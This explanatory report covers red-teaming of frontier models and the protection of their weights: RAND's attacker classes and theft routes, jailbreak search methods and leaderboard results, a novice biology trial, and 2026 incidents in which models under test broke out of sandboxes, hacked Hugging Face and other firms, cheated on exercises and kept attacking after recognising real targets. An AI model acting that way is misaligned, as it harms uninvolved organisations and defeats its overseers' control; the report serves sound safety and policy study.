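# Red-team testing and the protection of model weights as required safeguards for frontier AI

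## Why would a state require models to be tested and their weights guarded?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence when it is built. Since 2023, governments have increasingly wanted the companies that make such models to test them by deliberately trying to make them do harm, and to guard the training process and the finished model against theft and tampering. Guarding a model is less familiar than the ordinary duty to test a product before selling it, because the thing at risk is a file of numbers, and the reasons for guarding it depend on what the file contains.

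### What weights are and where the copies sit

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake to improve the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips repeat this process over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further by rewarding the outputs it wants and penalising those it does not. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from post-training.

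A model's weights store both its knowledge and its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A developer that builds a product around the model may also add filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Someone who copies the weights gets the refusals but not the filters.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent their theft, the American research organisation RAND put the size of frontier models at terabytes and expected it to grow substantially. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which is too much to email but fits easily on one hard drive. The size helps defenders somewhat, because a large copy is easier to notice or block as it leaves a network. The model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorise it.

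There is usually more than one copy of a model's weights. During training, the weights sit in the chips' memory, and the training software regularly saves them to storage so that a fault does not wipe out weeks of work. Once the model is finished, researchers load it to study it or to fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose), and employees use it for the company's own work. Servers hold it in memory to serve the public, usually through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model. Some customers run a copy on their own machines. RAND treats training, research, internal use, public service and customers' premises as five environments, each needing protection. The public service is hard to protect because customers expect it to answer at any hour, so the developer cannot keep that copy offline. RAND recommends gathering all copies onto a small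 number of monitored systems with restricted access. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy on a less secure machine can bypass the protections on all the others.

### What a thief gets

Most of the money goes into making the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the weights is cheap by comparison. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or under seven dollars per million words at RAND's ratio of four tokens to three words. A thief would need machines big enough to hold the model, though far fewer than were used to train it. The thief would also need to know the architecture,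 which RAND thinks they might infer from the structure of the weights.

The state has an interest in preventing the theft of model weights, rather than leaving it to the courts as a commercial loss, because of what the thief can do with them. A developer that runs its own model can watch how people use it, ban a user, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. The thief can also remove the model's refusals by training it a little more on examples of the behaviour they want, as researchers have repeatedly shown on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues judge that stolen weights would carry similar risks, made worse because closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation, customers or legal department to restrain them. The copy also can't be recalled. A hosting site can take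 a file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved it keeps it.

Some developers accept all of this and still publish their weights, for decent reasons. Bengio and colleagues say open weights let poorer institutions do research they could not otherwise afford and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. RAND's study excludes published models, since guarding one copy of a public file is pointless. The argument for guarding weights therefore applies only to models whose abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

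RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues, writing about theft rather than leaks, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

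### Theft and tampering

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality from integrity. The Meta leak was a failure of confidentiality, because outsiders obtained the weights but did not alter Meta's own copy. Integrity fails when someone tampers with the training data, the training software or the weights. For example, a contractor could slip documents into the training data that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain bank's name appears. The developer would then be selling a sabotaged product, and a defence that monitors only outgoing data would miss the sabotage.

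That example is invented. RAND names the poisoning of training data as a threat to AI systems but leaves it aside because its study covers only theft, and so most of the detailed work on weight security concerns confidentiality. But the two kinds of attack can begin with the same break-in. RAND's list of breaches includes the one at Google, and the 2010 *Wired* article that RAND cites reported that the hackers had been able to alter source code. An intruder who can reach the weights to copy them may well be able to change them.

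### Two activities called red-teaming

"Red-teaming" has two meanings. Model red-teaming means deliberately trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or get past its safeguards. A biologist might spend days finding out whether a model will help with a pathogen, or a tester might look for a phrasing that gets it to answer a request it would normally refuse. Security red-teaming means testing an organisation with a mock attack on its networks, buildings and staff, authorised by the organisation or its regulator. The attackers might trick an employee into giving up a password, or walk into an office with a borrowed badge. For the better-protected developers, RAND recommends an elite outside team that has substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and that also tests what a disloyal employee could do.

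Even careful writers confuse testing a model's responses with testing the security of its weights. Bengio and colleagues define red-teaming in one place as an attack on "an organisation's technological systems" and then mostly discuss testers who coax a model past its restrictions. This matters because a good result in one kind of test is no evidence about the other. A model may resist every tester who talks to it while its weights sit on a server that anyone with access to the building could steal.

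### Why each safeguard needs the other

Guarding weights against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and slows work, so nobody proposes it for every model. Red-teaming supplies much of the evidence for deciding which models warrant it. RAND expects the strength of protection to depend on each model's assessed risk, and has defined five security levels for this purpose. Several developers have likewise published policies that commit them to stronger security if they find that a model has reached some dangerous ability.

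The value of testing also depends on guarding the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for releasing those models rested heavily on the safeguards, which work only while the company is running the model. Someone who stole the weights would get the ability that worried the testers, without the filters, and could train away the refusals. If somebody altered the weights after testing, the results would no longer describe the model in use.

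A model's weights exist, and may be worth stealing, before anyone has finished testing the model. RAND suggests protecting potentially risky models by default if nobody has assessed them yet. Tests also miss some risks. Bengio and colleagues stress that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A developer that sets its security strictly by its test results will therefore under-protect any model whose dangers the testers overlooked.

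### From a pledge to a reporting duty

Developers have their own reasons to protect models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument for state involvement is that they will protect them only up to the value of their own loss, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. When RAND (2024) announced its findings, Sella Nevo, one of the study's authors, said, "Until recently, AI security was primarily a commercial concern". RAND adds that if each company works out its security in private, one team's idiosyncratic view of the threat can have consequences far beyond the company. Governments also hold classified intelligence, which companies lack, about who is attacking whom. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by the research centre GovAI on the American pledges of 2023, reports that the head of the National Security Agency and the US ambassador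 for cyberspace had both warned that rivals such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

In July 2023 several AI companies agreed to both safeguards in the voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first commitment was to red-team models internally and externally for dangers including biological and cyber risks and a model's ability to copy itself. The third was to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by limiting access to staff whose jobs required it and by running a programme to detect insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who might steal, leak or tamper with them. This commitment was still worded in business terms, with the companies promising to treat the weights as core intellectual property.

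Three months later President Biden moved from pledges towards a legal duty. Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute concerned with national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to. Each company would have to tell the federal government, on an ongoing basis, about:

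- its current and planned training of such models, including the physical and cyber protections it used to assure "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats";
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them;
- the results of model red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as steps to improve those results.

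The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds allowed officials to ask about a model before anyone knew what it could do. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against misuse. That rule is sensible if the concern is theft, because the risk then depends on the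 model's underlying abilities.

A company had to report the results of its model red-teaming, but it only had to describe how it protected the weights. The reporting section set no minimum security standard and did not require security red-teaming to test those protections, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. It was one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later White House order told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The pairing of testing with weight protection survived in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in California's law on frontier models. The federal government has since returned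 to testing. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials. In June Trump signed an order calling for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. Under this order, developers may choose to give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order expressly states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence.

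## What does red-team testing of a model involve, and what can it show?

Model red-teaming takes three forms. A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the public version of the model, with its refusals and filters working. A trial with human participants measures whether people who have the model accomplish more than people who don't. A reassuring result from one kind of test does not imply that the others would be reassuring too. A model whose filters never fail in a safeguard test may still be very dangerous if its weights are stolen.

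### How a test proceeds

Testers begin by choosing a harm and an attacker. "Biological misuse" is too vague to test, but a team can measure whether a student with almost no laboratory experience can grow cells and assemble DNA with an internet connection and no human help. The choice of attacker matters because an expert may learn nothing from a model that would help a beginner, and a beginner may be unable to tell the model's good advice from its bad.

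Developers also decide how much access testers get. Testers with only the public interface face the same refusals and filters as customers. That suits a test of safeguards but hampers a test of capabilities, since a refusal doesn't show what the model could have answered. For capability tests, developers therefore often supply a version with the filters switched off, or one trained not to refuse. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model on the task being tested, as a thief could, so a test through the public interface understates the danger from theft. However, deeper access gives outside testers more to leak, so developers have a reason to limit it.

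Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers improve their prompts and give the model software tools. They may run it as an agent, using a program that feeds the result of each action back to the model so it can choose the next one. They also decide how many tokens the model may use and how many attempts it gets. A model that fails with a small budget of tokens and attempts may succeed with a larger one, so a score means little unless testers report the budget too.

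To score a model, testers need to define success beforehand. This is easy in a hacking exercise, because the model either retrieves a hidden piece of text or doesn't. An answer about chemistry is harder to mark, because somebody has to judge whether it is specific enough to help. Experts' time is expensive, so testers may use another language model to mark the answers, then check a sample by hand.

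Once testers know what the model can do, they attack the safeguards on the version that customers use. A method of getting past those safeguards is called a jailbreak. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the researcher Xander Davies likens it to a recipe because it works consistently over the many exchanges that a harmful project would need.

When testers find a jailbreak, the developer patches it and the testers try again, since the patch may not cover a close variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Testers with a formal arrangement don't have this problem. Anthropic, for example, works with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation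 (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company credits them with material improvements to its security, though it is assessing its own partnership.

Finally, the testers write up what they did. A useful write-up states which version of the model they tested, what access and budget they had, how many attempts they made, and what counted as success. It normally leaves out the attacks that worked.

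### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

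Each of those exercises tests one skill, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or roughly 75 million words. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never completed the attack.

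A few weeks later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three completions to six may be partly due to luck. Even one success, however, shows that the model can take over the network.

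It is less clear what this ability would achieve outside the laboratory. In these simulations, the model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans to add active defences to later simulations, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

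### The price of a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the most detailed recent comparison of safeguards. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI through the same interfaces customers use. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains, covering chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified 500 more.

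Running every combination against every request would have cost too much, so the team tested the combinations in three stages. It first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of those were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. A combination that worked on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

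| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figures are estimates of what an attacker equipped with FAR.AI's own software would spend. They are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices, and they differ widely between models. An attacker whom Claude refuses can take the same request to Grok, so the public's protection depends heavily on the model with the weakest safeguards among those of comparable ability.

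The study also shows why testers have to repeat all their tests after a model is updated. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or easier.

The counts are probably too low. The team used a language model to mark the answers, then checked its marking by labelling 600 of them by hand. The model missed 23.6% of the successes overall and about a third of those in biology, but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers as successes. Nobody checked whether the instructions in the answers were correct. The study therefore measures how readily each product gives specific and dangerous-looking advice, but not how much damage a person could do with it.

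### A trial with 153 novices

To find out what people can do with such advice, researchers have to watch them try to use it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

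The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with models had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

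The novices with AI did not race ahead, even though models were already beating experts on written biology tests. This suggests that test scores alone can overstate how much a model helps novices. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while the people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

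The result is weak evidence that the models were safe, though. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. A determined attacker would presumably try harder than their participants, who had four hours of training in how to use the models. Of the participants with access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image.

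### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a safeguard and fail every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the failures, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

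p ≈ 3/n

If testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%. A safeguard that fails once in every hundred attempts would survive such a test about one time in twenty. At that failure rate, an attacker who keeps trying needs only 69 attempts for a better than even chance of getting through. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need three million attempts without a success.

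The same arithmetic applies to the two models for which FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak. Zero successes in 1,000 combinations gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that work. The team's building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. This figure is rough because the team spread its sample evenly over 23 basic strategies rather than over all combinations. There may well be no universal jailbreak for either model, but 1,000 failures cannot rule out a very large number of them.

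In practice the bound is often higher than 3/n. If the marker misses 24% of successes, as FAR.AI's did on its hand-labelled sample, 300 attempts count as only about 229, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.3%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so ten rewordings of one trick count as closer to one attempt than to ten.

The more serious problem is that attackers don't choose their methods at random. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of FAR.AI's random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those chosen by the experienced red-teamer. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer drew on general experience and had not tailored the attacks to either model. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust each attempt based on the model's last response, because these cost much more to run, although they can be especially effective against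 the most robust models. Davies, whose team has worked with most of the leading developers, says it has found jailbreaks in every frontier model it has tested, though the effort required has risen considerably. This is compatible with FAR.AI's two clean results, since a model can resist every ready-made attack and still be jailbroken by someone who studies it.

A test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. One completed takeover of The Last Ones shows that a model can do it, but earlier models' failed attempts, however many, could not have shown that they were incapable of it. FAR.AI likewise says of its own tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a model that fails lacks defences its competitors already use, while one that passes "is not certified secure".

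### What testers may fail to bring out

Limiting the number of tokens a model can use may cause a test to understate its abilities. To compare models over time, UK AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. In the network simulations, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. A criminal group or an intelligence service may be able to spend more than the testers did.

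Time also limits what testers can learn. UK AISI's first published results for Mythos Preview were out of date within weeks, when the institute received the newer checkpoint. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Trials with human participants are especially slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, which is a long time to ask a company to hold back a finished product. They finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026.

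Drew's *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* also reports that models are getting better at telling a test from real use. This adds to the difficulty of testing, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them without being safe. The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but in 2026 that turned out to have dangers of its own.

### Tests that caused harm

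A capability test measures a model with its usual protections off, so testers usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to stop its actions from reaching the outside world. In 2026 that isolation failed at several companies, and the models they were testing broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, improvised a message board, and searched other companies' computers for solutions to the exercises. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on dozens of its servers, and obtained some private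 data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

Much of this seems to have happened because some tasks were impossible. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they kept breaking into Hugging Face because they had concluded from public information about the exercises that an answer alone would not earn the marks. That was wrong for the version OpenAI was using, so continuing did not improve their scores. Of the agents that wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unauthorised, some withdrew and others continued.

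OpenAI could have noticed earlier. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals the company missed. OpenAI also had software that looks for misconduct in the reasoning a model writes as it works, but was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13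 July, which excludes the warnings in May.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models reached the internet without escaping their test environments, because Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests, had supplied environments with a working connection. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

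The three models involved behaved differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and kept going.
- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online, where 15 real systems ran it. Its written reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it must be in a simulation.
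- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds cautiously encouraging, but one scenario per model and no controlled comparison give little reason for encouragement. The behaviour of Mythos 5 also complicates the concern about models that recognise tests, because it made the opposite error and did real damage when it mistook a real situation for a test.

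Irregular was a common weak point. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of company names to a human oversight. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta then disclosed that its Muse Spark model had also exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI reported a further incident of its own at Irregular on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*. Irregular told Semafor, for *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), that no model had escaped a sandbox and that no issues remained open. Irregular's statement offers some reassurance about the models' sophistication, but not about how carefully three leading developers had checked their supplier's work.

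Both OpenAI and Anthropic then tightened their rules. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible. It is moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes, and it has built controls meant to prevent a single compromised system from being enough to reach the internet. It now requires reasoning monitors on every test and reinforcement learning (training by reward) run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

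Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and some higher-risk training, and briefly paused its own cyber tests. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, testing restarted with a new system that detects when a model tries to leave its environment or reaches the internet, blocks it at once and alerts the people in charge. Anthropic has also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation, and has unreleased models try to escape so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its agents and made requests of the outside organisations that test its unreleased models. Anthropic set all of these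 requirements itself.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it later acknowledged that the models were also at fault, because they had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has since conceded that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of problems this severe. To catch them, it has added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

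eSecurity Planet reports that when UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet with its cyber safeguards off, the model showed the same behaviour and took unauthorised actions there, though the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of when such access is justified. Live access makes a test more realistic, but it also exposes people to risk who never agreed to take part.

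## Who could steal model weights, and by what routes?

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* contains the most detailed public analysis of the possible thieves. Sella Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight in security), six people from the security industry, six government national security staff, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. With the experts' help, the team sorted attacks into five classes, listed 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method.

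### Five classes of attack

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable hacker | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
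| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

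Each OC class describes a kind of operation rather than an organisation, so the same government can run operations in two classes. RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo compares OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. Whether a developer faces OC5 therefore depends on how badly some government wants its weights, which may change from one model to the next.

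RAND puts a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher together in OC3 because they cost about the same to defend against. Nevo adds that a defender should expect both to get past the first line of defence, the gang by hacking and the researcher by already being inside. But an insider doesn't really fit on a scale of money and manpower, because someone with permission to read the weights may need no hacking skill.

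The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of employees who can read the weights, as a calculation Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris shows. In his example, 50 employees have access, and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With ten employees, it would be about 82%. Nevo thinks the assumed 98% is generous, because he doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people that well, given what the weights are worth and the bribes or threats the employees might face.

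### Nine kinds of route

An attack vector is one route an attacker can take towards the weights, and a real theft would probably combine several. RAND listed a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported attacks that had never become public. Most of the 38 vectors have long been used outside AI.

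Running unauthorised code, the first of RAND's nine categories, means making a machine carry out an attacker's instructions, usually by exploiting a flaw in its software. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so cannot have fixed. Attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. Compromising existing credentials, by stealing or guessing a password, is often easier. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with tailored phishing messages and similar tricks.

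More advanced attackers undermine the access control system itself, so that it accepts forged credentials. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Other attackers bypass the security system by finding an unguarded copy or entrance. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, much more than the size of a frontier model's weights, through a single access token that granted more access than its creator intended.

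Five routes are specific to AI. An attacker might exploit flaws in machine-learning software, tamper with that software before the developer installs it, or write a prompt that gets a model to run the attacker's code. They might also use a model's answers to work out its weights, which RAND calls model extraction, or to train an imitation. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access.

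RAND's next category covers data and networks that seem out of reach. Attackers can use a USB stick to infect a machine with no network connection, or they can tap a cable. They can also use side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as its sound or power use. The CIA once used microphones in an office below the embassy to pick up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine. A side channel could leak the key that decrypts the weights, even if it is too slow to leak terabytes of weights, as many people think.

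Physical attacks range from laptop theft to military takeover. Attackers posing as overnight janitors attached keystroke recorders to computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

In a supply chain attack, the intruder compromises a supplier to reach its customers. In the best-known case, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates and that the attackers chose more than 200 of them to exploit, including Microsoft and several US government departments. The attackers had about 14 months of undetected access.

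The last category, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, and gaining leverage over the company itself. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade after recruiters appealed to her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anybody. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, or that the company is too secretive, could hand over material believing they were helping a cause they supported.

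### What the scores mean

RAND scored every vector for every class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
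| Using a single zero-day, found or bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

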